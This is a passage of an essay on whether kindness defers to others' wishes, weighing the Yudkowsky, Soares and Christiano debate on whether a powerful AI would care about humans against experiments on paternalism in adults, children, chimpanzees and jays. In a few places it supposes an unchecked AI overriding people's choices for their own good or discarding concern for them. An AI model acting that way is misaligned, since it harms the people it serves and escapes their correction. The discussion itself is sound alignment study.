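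Human ancestors also formed alliances before they could reason explicitly about who owed what to whom. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution took shortcuts, and that feelings for friends, lovers and family blurred together into general goodwill. They imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might care a quarter as much about a relative who shared 12.5% of their genes as about one who shared 50%, and deal with everybody else by explicit agreement. If human alliances had worked like that, we might feel nothing for strangers.

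The last peculiarity is cultural. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and regards them as equals, played an important part in ending most slavery. They would like to think people could have reached the same conclusion without it, but doubt that history supports this. They would be "only saddened, not shocked" to learn that just 1% of alien species cared about others as different from them as we are.

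Religion seems to deserve this credit, but that doesn't show that abolition needed religion. Many slaveholders were also Christians and quoted scripture to defend slaveholding. In Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves by force in a revolution that began in 1791, which suggests that their power to resist mattered too, not only other people's beliefs about their souls.

Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the long list of causes. As he understood Yudkowsky, about ten features of human history had made us kind, including the need to trade favors, the use of empathy to predict people, and religion. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think these features favored kindness unusually strongly in humans. Each seemed to contribute separately, he thought, and other species would have their own accidents that pushed them toward kindness.

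How exceptional human kindness is depends heavily on how its causes combine. Suppose a species has an even chance of having each of ten features. If kindness required all ten, only one species in 1,024 would be kind. If any one of them were enough to produce a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 would have some. If the amount of kindness depended on the number of features, most species would be fairly similar, since about 95% of them would have at least three. If kindness had a single cause, humans could be much more exceptional, because half of all species would lack it completely.

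Yudkowsky could reply that anyone who lists the causes of human kindness by studying humans will find causes that humans have. Christiano allowed for this but thought he could easily list ten more candidates. If there were twenty possible causes and each species had about half of them, humans would be quite ordinary even if they had every cause on Yudkowsky's list.

Christiano's reply is convincing about kindness in general. But the causes don't all favor the same sort of kindness.

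| Human peculiarity | How it could make people kinder | What kind of help it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Using one's own mind to predict others | Another person's pain feels bad | Relief of pain, but projection where tastes differ |
| Trading favors | Helpful people get help in return | Help that the recipient wants |
| Family feeling that extends to strangers | People treat strangers a little like relatives | Often the benefactor's idea of what is good for them |
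| Belief in souls that are equal before God | Distant strangers matter | Equal standing, but also conversion |

Only trading favors clearly rewards deferring to what others want, since an unwanted favor is unlikely to earn one in return. The missionaries are the most awkward case. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Christians felt they had to convert foreigners, by force if persuasion failed, because they cared about them and wanted to save them from hell. So the belief that helped end slavery also gave people a reason to override others' choices for their own good.

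If only two of ten causes of kindness favored deference, and a species had an even chance of having each cause, a quarter of all species would have neither of those two. Almost all would still have some kindness. The numbers are invented, but they show why Christiano's argument supports his conclusion less strongly for deferential kindness than for kindness in general.

Christiano also thought that AI training has its own pressures toward kindness. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce something more like ice cream and condoms, which satisfy human drives without serving the purpose those drives evolved for. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had just explained how weaker pressures left humans kind in circumstances that evolution never tested. Nobody has explained why drives should survive a change of circumstances in one case and go wrong in the other, so confident predictions either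 way seem premature.

### Learning from people who objected

One reader of Soares and Christiano's exchange thought that people learned restraint from the victims of clumsy caring. In this reader's view, deference came from scientists and philosophers taking account of the victims' complaints and working out better ways to care, not from evolution or the brain's reward system. The reader considered the victims' power to force a change essential to this process.

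The reader supported this by comparing how people treat friends with how they treat things they love that can't object. Someone who loved their country's culture and could rewrite any part of it would probably change so much that others who love it would hardly recognize it. Many people love dogs but would make them prettier, cleaner and more obedient if they could. Yet few people would remake their friends to suit their own tastes, even with godlike power. The reader thought an AI would care about us the way we care about dogs and cultures, because nobody can push back during training as effectively as people have pushed back against one another.

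The comparison between dogs and friends is a good one because people feel affection for both. Breeders have given some dogs such flat faces that they struggle to breathe, and the dogs had no say in it. But friends, unlike dogs, can explain what they want, and they have complicated plans that a well-meaning change could ruin. Either difference might account for some of people's restraint toward friends, even without any history of resistance.

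A commenter also questioned whether friendship was a good model for the attitude we want in an AI. People stop valuing a friend's goals after a betrayal, and to some extent they track how useful the friend is as an ally. They also seem to check that the friend is friendly by instinct rather than calculation. A rule of caring about another person's goals unconditionally might be simpler than friendship, but human friendship would not be an example of that rule.

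When people push back against a benefactor, they can teach him what they dislike and give him a reason to stop. An AI could learn what people dislike from books, which contain a vast number of complaints about husbands, missionaries and kings. It doesn't need to repeat thousands of years of mistakes to know that people hate being improved against their will. Books are less able to give a benefactor a reason to stop, because he can read every complaint and decide that the people who made them were wrong.

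The power to object can't be the whole reason people respect others' choices, because they often carry out the wishes of the dead, who have no such power. A son may keep his mother's ugly clock on the mantelpiece for decades because she asked him to. Christiano made the more general point that human kindness evidently extends to creatures that took no part in the cultural process that produced it. For example, a few people try to find out what cows want, even though cows never negotiated with anyone.

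These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because living people insist on the respect in many of them. Courts enforce wills, and people who hope others will respect their own last wishes have a reason to uphold the custom. Campaigners object on behalf of cows. But nobody will punish the son if he sells the clock, so at least some respect seems to extend to those who can't demand it.

### When the incentives are gone

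The son's loyalty to a clock illustrates the difference between cooperating with people and caring about them. *Response to nostalgebraist* discusses this difference in reply to a writer who could not imagine brilliant machines failing to notice that ruthlessly undercutting one another left them all worse off. The essay agrees that cooperation can be clever but denies that it requires kindness. Most humans have inborn drives that lead them to value friendship and compassion for their own sake. An agent without such drives might cooperate only while doing so benefited it.

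A motive could outlast its rewards for several reasons. Feelings are quicker than calculation, and they can persist when a calculation would come out differently, just as people still crave sugar when they have plenty to eat. People may also avoid friends who seem calculating. In that case, the most successful strategy is to care about friends sincerely, and someone who does that will keep caring after it stops benefiting them. People also absorb values from those around them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this readiness to absorb values is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

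A mind that examines its own motives might still discard them. Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It notices that it treats distant people differently, and could remove the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or to no one. People face a similar choice when they realize they would rescue a drowning child in front of them but give nothing to save one far away. Some start giving to charity, while others decide that they owe distant strangers nothing. Few conclude that they should let the nearby child drown.

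Human concern for horses outlasted their usefulness, but for far fewer horses. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and that the remaining horses are there because some people care about them and like having them around. That concern is also largely on human terms. Owners decide which horses to breed, and a horse that throws its riders may get less care than one that seems to enjoy the work.

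Christiano, replying to Soares, stressed that acting on a trace of concern takes very few resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would readily spend more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. So some respect would probably survive if it took few enough resources. But respect that survives only because it takes so little will give way to any strong competing reason, as people's concern for hens gives way to their wish for eggs.

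Respect for other people's choices may also fade over generations. Another participant in these debates argued that people internalize whatever conduct their society rewards. If slaughtering animals were illegal and taboo, most people would probably grow up believing it was wrong. Few believe it now, because slaughter is legal and widely accepted. On this view, a man who learned to respect others when he had to may keep doing so after he becomes rich and powerful, but his grandchildren, who never had to, may not learn it.

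One commenter asked how rare it is for a human to be kind enough to be trusted with great power over weaker creatures. If the answer is one in a thousand, the processes that shape human character fall about ten bits short of reliably producing such people, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. That is small compared with the 200 bits in the brother's list of weights, which suggests that human character comes fairly close. But nobody knows the real proportion, and the calculation assumes that at least some people are kind enough.

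History can't settle that, because no human has ever been permanently safe from everyone else. Even the most powerful kings needed soldiers, grew old and worried about rivals. People have often kept respecting others' choices after a particular incentive to do so disappeared, but they always had other incentives. An agent that had eliminated all its rivals, and expected no new ones, would have no such reasons for restraint.

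## What adults do when they can choose for someone else

Economists can remove most of the outside reasons for restraint when someone makes a single small decision. They ask participants to decide something for a stranger they will never meet, and pay them the same whatever they decide. The stranger can't quarrel with them, leave them or form a coalition against them. Participants may still want to look good to the experimenters.

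### Free to make a mistake

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) studied 8,004 Americans in August 2019 and another 6,033 in January 2020, in samples that broadly matched the adult population. Each participant decided for one worker from an online labor market. The worker was about to choose between a safe $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. He had the odds wrong and was going to take the gamble, though he would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds. The participant knew all this. In the first study, one decision in five took effect.

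Some participants could take the choice away from the worker and give him the $4, or do nothing. Others could tell him the true odds and let him choose, or do nothing. In the second study only, another group had to pick one of the two payments for him.

| What the participant could do | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Take the choice away and give him the $4 | 33.5% / 30.0% did | 35.4% did |
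| Tell him the true odds | 85.9% / 87.5% did | 82.5% did |
| Pick one payment for him | Not tested | 69.8% picked the $4 |

In the first study, the left-hand figure is for workers who had miscalculated the odds, and the right-hand figure is for workers who had received wrong information. Participants decided much the same way whether or not the mistake was the worker's fault, and Republicans decided much like other participants.

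The first row is puzzling if most people are deferentially kind. The worker wants the $4, so a purely deferential benefactor would give it to him, unless he also cares about choosing for himself. About two thirds of participants didn't give it to him. Some of them must have thought the gamble was better for him, since 30.2% of the people who had to pick for him picked it. But the other 69.8% picked the $4, and only 35.4% of participants were willing to impose it when they could leave the choice to him. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so we can subtract one share from the other. The difference, 34.4%, is the estimated share who believed he would be better off with the $4 and would still leave him free to lose it. These participants seem to treat the decision as his, much as Groll thinks a doctor should treat Bob's decision about the feeding tube, which is a kind of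 respect distinct from deferential kindness.

The last row comes closer to measuring deferential kindness. These participants knew what the worker wanted and couldn't let him choose for himself, and three in ten gave him the other option. The gamble pays $5 on average, so perhaps they thought the extra expected dollar was good for him regardless of how he felt about risk.

Some of the people who gave the worker the gamble may have clicked without thinking. If the 17.5% who declined to tell him the true odds were all choosing at random, they would be half of the careless people, and the same number would have given him the gamble by accident when they had to pick. That would still leave 12.7% who gave it to him on purpose.

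The 30.2% figure could also greatly understate how many people follow their own standard. The worker always preferred the safe payment of $4, so a participant who thought everybody should play safe gave him what he wanted without deferring to him. Bartling and colleagues found that participants who disliked risk themselves were the most likely to choose the $4, which suggests that this happened. If people who followed their own standard were evenly split between safety and the gamble, another 30% gave him the $4 for that reason, and only about 40% were following his wishes. To separate the two groups, the researchers would have needed a second set of workers who preferred the gamble.

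### Removing the impatient option

Ambuehl and colleagues did vary what participants knew about the stranger. In the summer of 2018 they gave 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne, mostly students, control over a stranger's choice between payments such as these:

| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €12 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

Participants could remove any of the options as long as one remained. They could also write the stranger a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove an option to express an opinion. The stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that was left. Removing an option therefore couldn't spare the stranger effort or temptation. Each participant had a one in four chance of being matched with a real recipient.

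On average, participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%, while 38.3% of participants never removed anything. A person who leaves every option in place may be respectful or may not care, but most of these participants did care about strangers to some extent. When they could raise another recipient's payment by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86.3% did. One who left the options alone explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

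The impatient option in the table is a strange one to prefer, because a person would have to value a euro today more than three times as much as a euro in six months. Participants who removed it may only have been trying to stop the recipient from choosing it by mistake. To test this, the economists replaced the two dates with two currencies, both paid out on the day of the session. Each recipient had a private exchange rate between the currencies, so there was no impatience for participants to disapprove of. Participants removed an option and called the removal helpful in 11.7% of these rounds, compared with 26.0% of the original ones. Preventing mistakes could therefore explain a little under half of the well-meant removals in the original rounds, and the rest look like disapproval of impatience.

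When the economists delayed every payment by a week, removals became slightly more common, if anything, so participants didn't seem to be protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash either.

In another part of the experiment, participants learned how the stranger described himself. The limit they set on early payments was on average 31 cents lower for impatient people who often regretted their decisions than for impatient people who were happy with theirs. That is a small difference, since the largest early payment on offer was €5. They treated patient people who often regretted their patience almost exactly like the happy impatient people, although they expected the patient ones to take about €1 less in early payment. So they gave some weight to how people felt about their own habits, as a benefactor who cares about extrapolated volition would.

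Participants also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. Patient participants set stricter limits than impatient ones, but both groups expected their limits to constrain people about equally often. Patient participants therefore tended to overrule more people than they realized. They were mispredicting choices that they were already unwilling to defer to. Correcting this error might have made some participants more lenient, though others would presumably have been glad to hear that their limit was needed.

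Participants' views on real policies followed the same pattern. Those who drank less were keener on raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction, where they would not have to pay them.

### Patches instead of cash

A donor who doesn't know what somebody wants can give cash, which suits almost any wish. So ignorance can't easily explain why donors in the experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues overwhelmingly chose nicotine patches for a smoker who valued them at less than their price. Donors may have worried that he would spend the cash on cigarettes, but the result held when the economists replaced the cash with food stamps. Food stamps would also have freed some of his own money for cigarettes, though. The result also held when exercise replaced the patches.

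Donors may also have thought that he would want the patches if he weren't addicted. They would then be deferring to the preferences he would have without the addiction, and the choice between money and patches can't rule this out. But someone benefiting him by their own standards would also say that he would want the patches if he weren't addicted.

In one version of the experiment, some donors could give only money and others only patches, and those who could give patches gave 40% more on average. Suppose the typical donor gives $100 in cash or $140 worth of patches. If a smoker values patches at 80% of their price, they are worth $112 to him, and he does better with the donor who ignores his preference for cash. He does worse if he values them at less than about 71% of their price. Donors who follow their own standard can choose something the recipient values less but also give more of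 it, because people give more readily when they approve of what they are giving.

### Guessing for someone who can't answer

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. They call this substituted judgment. The relative is supposed to defer entirely to the patient's preferences and set aside any view of what would be best.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviews studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict what patients would want. The studies put hypothetical situations to patients and surrogates and compared their answers. According to *Accuracy of surrogate decision making* (2006), a summary on the palliative-care blog Pallimed, the review covered 16 studies and found that the answers matched 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did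 no better than those the law would have appointed by default. On a yes-or-no question, a surrogate would score 68% by knowing the answer 36% of the time and guessing at random the rest of the time.

Even people in long marriages sometimes misjudge what their spouses would want. In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007), husbands and wives were wrong about each other's treatment preferences 13% of the time in a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one involving physical pain. They tended to project their own preferences onto their spouses.

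A wife who predicts that her husband would want what she wants may be projecting, or they may really agree. Marks and Arkes (2008) therefore used data from seriously ill patients and their surrogates to build a measure of whether surrogates mistakenly substitute their own wishes for the patient's. A surrogate who does this every time can still have a respectable average accuracy. If a couple agree about 74% of treatments, a wife who always gives her own answer will be right 74% of the time. But she will be wrong every time they differ, and those are the only cases in which deferring to him would change the decision.

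These are failures to understand, and most of the relatives were presumably trying to get the answer right. But people who act for patients sometimes know what the patient wanted and do something else. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organization, described research in which some treatments "directly contradicted" patients' preferences because someone thought the treatments were in the patients' best interest. The people deciding were more likely to overrule a patient's values when they expected the treatment to help.

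When someone chooses for another person, it can be hard to tell from the choice whether they followed that person's preferences or their own standards. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) gave a nationally representative sample descriptions of older hospital patients and varied details such as whether the patient had dementia. Respondents were much less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment if the patient did. They may have thought that few people with dementia would want it, or they may have judged for themselves that such a life was less worth prolonging, and either reason would lead to the same recommendation.

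### What asking can fix

The researchers had to ask the patients to find out that the relatives had guessed wrong. If a patient can still speak, asking about the decision at hand removes nearly all of this error, leaving only misunderstandings and later changes of mind.

A general conversation some years earlier helps much less. The spouses in the 2007 study showed similar patterns of error whether or not they had discussed the subject. Their conversations may have covered machines and funerals but not severe pain, or people may hear what they expect to hear. Either way, a benefactor who relies on asking needs to ask a specific question, preferably just before acting on the answer.

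Research on gifts suggests the same. Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn compared gifts that recipients had asked for with gifts that givers thought up themselves. In one of their studies, described in the Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting*, recipients made an Amazon wish list of ten products before other participants chose gifts for them. A giver with such a list already knows what the recipient wants. But according to the research abstract, quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Are the best gifts surprises or things the recipient specifically asks for?*, givers expected recipients to find unrequested gifts more thoughtful than recipients actually did. Givers were more willing to buy what recipients wanted when recipients asked for one particular thing instead of providing a list. They also thought recipients would like money less than a gift they had asked for,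 but recipients said they would like money more.

One set of studies is limited evidence, though Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015) describe much other research in which givers misjudge what recipients like. If the finding is right, givers ignore wish lists mostly because they misjudge what recipients want, even though it looks like a refusal to defer. A brother who ignores his sister's list and buys her a surprise may believe she most wants to be surprised, but he would need to ask her about that too.

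Asking does nothing about a benefactor who has understood the answer and disagrees with it. Suppose a benefactor has to choose between two treatments or two gifts, misreads the other person 32% of the time, and overrules what he thinks the person wants 30% of the time. The person then gets what she wants in

0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 57%

of cases. (The second term is there because a benefactor who overrules a wish he has misread gives her the right thing by accident.) If he asks first and she answers clearly, the figure rises to 70%. Asking has removed every modelling error, but the failure rate has fallen only from 43% to 30%. The two percentages come from very different situations, one involving relatives and life support and the other strangers and a few dollars, so the result is only an illustration. It does show why a benefactor can become a perfect listener and still often fail to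 give people what they want.

Real benefactors seem to fall between these extremes, as the mixed motives in *Knowledge and Freedom* suggest. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) use an experiment with a representative American sample to study how paternalism depends on how alike two people are. They try to separate interventions that reflect the benefactor's own preferences from those that reflect beliefs about the other person's preferences.

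Benefactors may also doubt that an answer is the person's settled view, in which case they can impose a wait and then ask again. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) studies mandatory waiting periods and outright limits on risky behavior as rules that people can impose on others. A waiting period is enough for a deferential benefactor who suspects the choice is impulsive, but someone who thinks the risk is bad for people whatever they decide will still want the limit.

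### Is deference widespread?

People outside the United States are also reluctant to take choices away. In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues report a survey experiment with about 60,000 people in nationally representative samples from 58 countries. Overall, people preferred soft paternalism, which leaves the choice open, to hard paternalism, which removes it. The gap varied widely between and within countries. It was larger where people had more economic security and where democracy was better established, and people's preferences also differed with age, education and religiosity. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people learn a good part of their restraint from the society around them. In the Cologne experiment, which had a European sample, more than a third of participants never removed an option.

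Christiano's claim that humans give other people's wishes at least a tiny weight is consistent with these experiments, in which most participants gave them far more. They informed a mistaken stranger when they could, and many adjusted their limits to how the stranger felt. But the conditions favored deference. The beneficiaries were other adult humans, whom most people have learned to treat as entitled to their own choices, and deferring to them cost the benefactor no money. Christiano's argument is about weaker creatures without that standing, which none of these experiments included.

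The results also cast some doubt on the stronger claim that deference is the ordinary human way of being kind. When benefactors had an opinion about what was good for the other person, that opinion often determined what the person got. It almost entirely decided the outcome for the smoker with diabetes, and had some effect for the impatient strangers in Cologne. This is roughly what Soares expects of a mind with many preferences, of which respect for other people's is only one. But the harm was slight. Nobody in these experiments could impose anything nearly as bad as death, and a stranger who wanted €4 today and had to take €2 today and €12 later would probably not stay upset for long.

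People who would restrict a stranger over a few euros might be either more or less careful when something important is at stake. In the Cologne data, participants removed a stranger's impatient option 2.9 percentage points more often for each additional euro the stranger would forfeit by choosing it. One would expect this trend if most people put only a finite weight on other people's choices. Nobody knows whether it continues when the stakes are someone's savings or health, and people also object more strongly to losing their say over those.

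## When children give others what those others want

Adults have had decades to learn how their society expects helpers to behave, so it is hard to tell from their choices which kind of kindness comes more easily. Young children have had far less time to learn this. If they can help in one way years before another, the later way may require something that the earlier one doesn't.

The order of development is only weak evidence about complexity. A child may be late at a task because they lack the words, memory or interest for it. The order can also depend on where the child grows up. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* (Hoicka, Soy-Telli et al., 2021) reports that American and Australian children generally pass tests about other people's beliefs before tests about their knowledge, while children in China, Iran and Turkey tend to do the reverse. The simpler subject is presumably the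 same in all five countries, so simplicity alone doesn't seem to determine the order. A mind unlike a child's may learn in yet another order. For example, engineers built machines that could divide long before they built one that walked well, although children walk years before they can do long division.

### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether toddlers understand that another person can like what they dislike. They studied 81 infants of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months. An experimenter sat across the table with a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. The children tried both foods, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted each food, showing delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli for about half of the children, and the reverse for the rest. She then held out her hand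 midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

A child might give her the child's own favorite food, get rid of the food the child didn't want, or give her the food she had enjoyed. The table's top three rows show the results each habit would produce, and the bottom two show what the children did. The percentages exclude children who gave her nothing.

| | Gave the food she liked, when that was crackers | Gave the food she liked, when that was broccoli |
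|---|---|---|
| Children who give their own favorite | All | None |
| Children who give away what they don't want | None | All |
| Children who give what she enjoyed | All | All |
| 14-month-olds | 72% | 13% |
| 18-month-olds | 76% | 69% |

The 14-month-olds mostly gave the experimenter crackers regardless of which food she had liked, as if they were projecting their own preference onto her. The 18-month-olds mostly gave her the food she had enjoyed, even when it was broccoli.

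The evidence on the 14-month-olds is thin, because 68% of them gave the experimenter nothing. When she liked broccoli, only eight gave her anything, and seven of those gave crackers. If they had picked a bowl at random, at least seven of the eight would have picked crackers about 3.5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the sample is small. More infants gave nothing when she liked broccoli (81%) than when she liked crackers (54%). Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some were perturbed by a person who seemed to want broccoli. An infant who hesitates for that reason has noticed a difference in taste but doesn't yet know what to do about it.

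Even 18-month-olds may not all be old enough to give others what they want. When the experimenter liked broccoli, the younger half of the 18-month-olds gave her the wrong food 50% of the time, and the older half only 8% of the time. The two halves were barely a month apart in age and included only 26 children in total.

The toddlers might have wanted to make the experimenter smile again, without understanding that she wanted anything. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this, because the children laughed at her disgusted face and seemed to find it more interesting than the happy one. But they accept that the children may have understood only tastes in food rather than desires in general.

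Six of the 18-month-olds held out a food that both they and the experimenter liked, then took it back. They evidently knew what she wanted but were reluctant to part with it. Children this age can already understand what someone wants without being willing to give it.

Fourteen-month-olds can do more than project, however. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) cites research in which children of that age helped other people reach their goals. Such help is most reliable when the goal is obvious, as when somebody is reaching for a dropped object. *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) found that 18-month-olds readily helped in a variety of situations. Infants therefore seem to act on a wish they can see before they can act on one they have to work out from an earlier smile. They may fall back on projection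 when the other person's wish isn't visible, and they don't stop projecting once they pass the broccoli test. At around 18 months, toddlers still tend to comfort a distressed person by offering their own favorite toy.

### When toddlers understand other people's desires

Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe two bodies of evidence that suggest conflicting accounts of how children come to understand helping and desire. *Learning to reason about desires* cites later research that also points to a change between 14 and 18 months, and it investigates whether training could make the change happen earlier. If it can, the usual age depends partly on what infants have seen. Repacholi and Gopnik thought that children might learn about desires through frustration, when adults misunderstand what they want or refuse to give it to them.

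Parents report a later age. Hoicka and colleagues asked them whether their child understood that other people sometimes have different desires, for example that someone might like broccoli even if the child doesn't. The answers imply that half of children understand this at 28 or 29 months, and three quarters at 32 or 33 months. Parents may miss abilities that an experiment can reveal. They may also apply a stricter standard, since a toddler can hand over broccoli once without understanding that people's tastes differ in general.

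Some psychologists think that children under about four don't understand a desire as one person's point of view. On this account, a toddler learns that broccoli is the right thing to give this woman, much as a lid is the right thing to put on a pot, and would pass the test without thinking about her mind. A benefactor might therefore be able to defer in simple cases with a much cruder pointer to what others want than an adult has. It would presumably fail when people's desires conflict, and according to *What will you want tomorrow?*, children only begin to understand direct conflicts of desire at three or four. The same study found that children, unlike adults, mispredict what another person will want in the future, which matters for any benefactor who hopes to serve someone's later wishes as well as their present ones.

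Children who know what another person wants may still not give it when they want something themselves. In a 2010 study, the psychologists Cristina Atance, Julie Bélanger and Andrew Meltzoff asked preschoolers to choose a gift for their mothers, whose desires differed from their own. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds, but three-year-olds chose better gifts if they had received, or expected to receive, what they wanted themselves. Getting a toy doesn't teach a child anything about mothers, so the children's own desires must have caused at least some of the bad gifts. This supports Soares's general point that a benefactor's other wants can distort its help, and suggests that satisfying those wants can reduce the distortion.

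### Giving the better cup

By the age of three, many children will refuse a request in order to help the person who made it. In *When kids know better* (2013), Alia Martin and Kristina Olson had an experimenter ask three-year-olds for objects that wouldn't serve her purpose. For example, she wanted to pour some water and asked for a cup that the child knew was cracked. Many children gave her an intact cup instead. Nicholson, in *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, says there were 58 children and mentions other pairs of objects, such as a working marker and a dried-up one.

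When the task was to throw things in the trash, the children handed over whatever the experimenter asked for. They also gave her a broken object when it was useful for some unconventional purpose (BPS Research Digest, 2013). So they didn't simply prefer objects that worked. When they saw her about to use an object that didn't suit her goal, they warned her without being asked.

Psychologists call this paternalistic helping, but it is paternalistic only in the weak sense, because a woman who wants to drink water gets what she wants when a child gives her a cup that holds water.

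Five-year-olds sometimes go further. Martin and colleagues introduced them to a child on a video screen, Benjamin for boys and Simone for girls, and told them the child was in another room. Benjamin said he wanted chocolate. In one version, his mother then reminded him that chocolate always made him really sick, and he agreed. He never said he wanted to avoid being sick. The participants could send him either the chocolate or another snack.

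When a child asked for chocolate and the other snack was fruit snacks, 15 of 20 participants sent him the chocolate if it was harmless, but only 5 of 20 did if it would make him sick. When the other snack was carrots, 17 of 20 sent the chocolate if it was harmless, and 15 of 20 did even if it would make him sick. Almost all the participants could remember what he had asked for. They could also respect an unusual wish, since 15 of 20 sent carrots to a child who asked for carrots instead of chocolate.

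The children seem to have weighed the stomach ache against the disappointment. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to Benjamin, fruit snacks 7 and carrots 2, and being sick takes away 5. Harmful chocolate is then worth 5, less than the fruit snacks but more than the carrots. Someone who picked the option with the highest total would choose as most of the children did. These children gave someone else's choice some, but not unlimited, weight, like many of the adults in Cologne who removed a stranger's impatient option.

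It's unclear whose standard the children used. They might have thought that being sick is bad for Benjamin whatever he says, or they might have predicted that he would be happier in the end with fruit snacks, which is closer to serving his extrapolated volition. Martin and colleagues leave this open and add that the children may have wanted to avoid blame. The children's explanations didn't help much, because only four of the 15 who withheld the harmful chocolate said that it might make Benjamin sick.

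The experiment doesn't show that this kind of overriding begins at five. Martin and colleagues chose five-year-olds because they thought younger children would struggle to keep the wish, its consequences and the alternatives in mind at once. A younger child might fail for that reason even if they cared just as much about the stomach ache.

### Chimpanzees and the wrong straw

*Chimpanzees help others with what they want* (Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello, 2019) compared children with chimpanzees. Forty German children, aged between three and a half and four, chose which of two sticks to push across to an adult. They had learned, by fetching marbles for themselves, that only the long stick could get a marble out of a box. The adult reached for one of the sticks. Sometimes she had the marble box on her lap, and sometimes only a bucket, so she didn't need the long stick. Eight chimpanzees made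 a similar choice between a long straw and a short one, for a partner who sometimes had a box of juice to drink from.

The table gives the share of trials in which the helper provided the long tool.

| What the partner reached for, and the situation | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Long tool, with a reward to fetch | 94% | 66% |
| Long tool, with nothing to fetch | 95% | 47% |
| Short tool, with a reward to fetch | 55% | 49% |
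| Short tool, with nothing to fetch | 36% | 53% |

When the adult reached for the short stick, children were more likely to give her the long stick if she needed the long one. Chimpanzees didn't correct their partners in this way. Hepach and colleagues conclude that both species help, but only the children were paternalistic.

The paper's title says chimpanzees help others get what they want, but the figures support a weaker claim. A deferential chimpanzee would have pushed over the short straw whenever its partner reached for it, and these chimpanzees did so only about half the time. With no juice to fetch, they gave the long straw slightly less often when their partner reached for it than when the partner reached for the short one, so the request itself seems to have made no difference. Their help rose above chance only when the partner reached for the straw it needed. Only the children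 overrode requests in this experiment, but they also responded to requests far more strongly than the chimpanzees did. With nothing to fetch, they gave the long stick 95% of the time if the adult reached for it and 36% of the time if she didn't.

The comparison can't establish much about chimpanzees as a species, because it included only eight, all of which needed a good deal of training. Hepach and Tomasello (2025), in *Instrumental helping motivations of children and chimpanzees*, point out that chimpanzees reliably help in many other circumstances, but also see important differences in motive.

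Children also corrected the adult less often when she couldn't tell which stick was longer. Half of the children saw an adult who had a clear view of both sticks. When she needed the long stick but reached for the short one, they gave her the long one 78% of the time. For the other half, covers made the sticks look about the same length from the adult's side, and the figure fell to 33%. If the children were correcting innocent mistakes, we would expect the covers to raise the figure, since they make such a mistake more likely. In Martin and Olson's experiments, where only the child could see that the object was broken, children corrected the adult between 52% and 69% of the time. Perhaps the covers made children wonder whether they were missing something themselves, a possibility Hepach and colleagues had considered beforehand. If so, these children complied out of uncertainty, as the robot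 does in the off-switch game.

Hepach and colleagues trace human paternalism to a past in which people foraged together and chose their partners. Someone who depends on a partner to hunt has a reason to keep that partner healthy, regardless of what the partner asks for. Partner choice also rewards giving partners what they want, so the same evolutionary pressure could have favored both kinds of help. The balance would depend on how much a helper loses when a partner falls ill compared with when a partner leaves.

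### Jays that feed their mates

Eurasian jays may be able to do something like the broccoli task. Males feed their mates during courtship, and Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues reported in 2013 that when a male had watched his mate eat her fill of one kind of larva, he tended to give her a different kind. He didn't do this when he hadn't been able to see her eat, which suggests that he wasn't just reacting to how she behaved when he fed her. In a follow-up experiment, the male's own appetite biased his choice when it conflicted with hers, but didn't completely determine it. Similarly, the preschoolers chose better gifts once they had what they wanted themselves.

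A jay could manage this with a simple rule, such as "give her what she hasn't just been eating". A jay following it would adjust to her changing appetite without any concept of desire, and the rule works because jays, like people, tire of a food. If the finding holds up, a benefactor can track one kind of wish with a very simple mechanism, at least where evolution has favored it. But in 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues published five experiments, including replications of earlier work, on whether jays hiding food take account of what an onlooker wants or can see. They found little evidence that the birds take account of either. The experiments concerned hiding food rather than sharing it, so they don't refute the feeding result, but they make it less secure.

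### What the order can show

Put together, the experiments with children suggest a sequence.

| What the child does | Youngest age in these studies |
|---|---|
| Hands over what someone is visibly trying to get | 14 months |
| Gives what the child likes, when the other person's wish isn't visible | 14 months |
| Gives what the other person likes, although the child prefers something else | 18 months |
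| Helps in a different way from the one the person is attempting, to serve the person's goal | 18 months |
| Withholds what someone wants although that person knows the risk | 5 years |

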